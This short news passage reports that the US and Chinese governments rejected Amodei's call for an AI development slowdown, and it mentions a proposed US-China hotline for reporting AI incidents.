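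Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September, President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let each country learn of the other's accidents, but not check how fast the other was developing its models.
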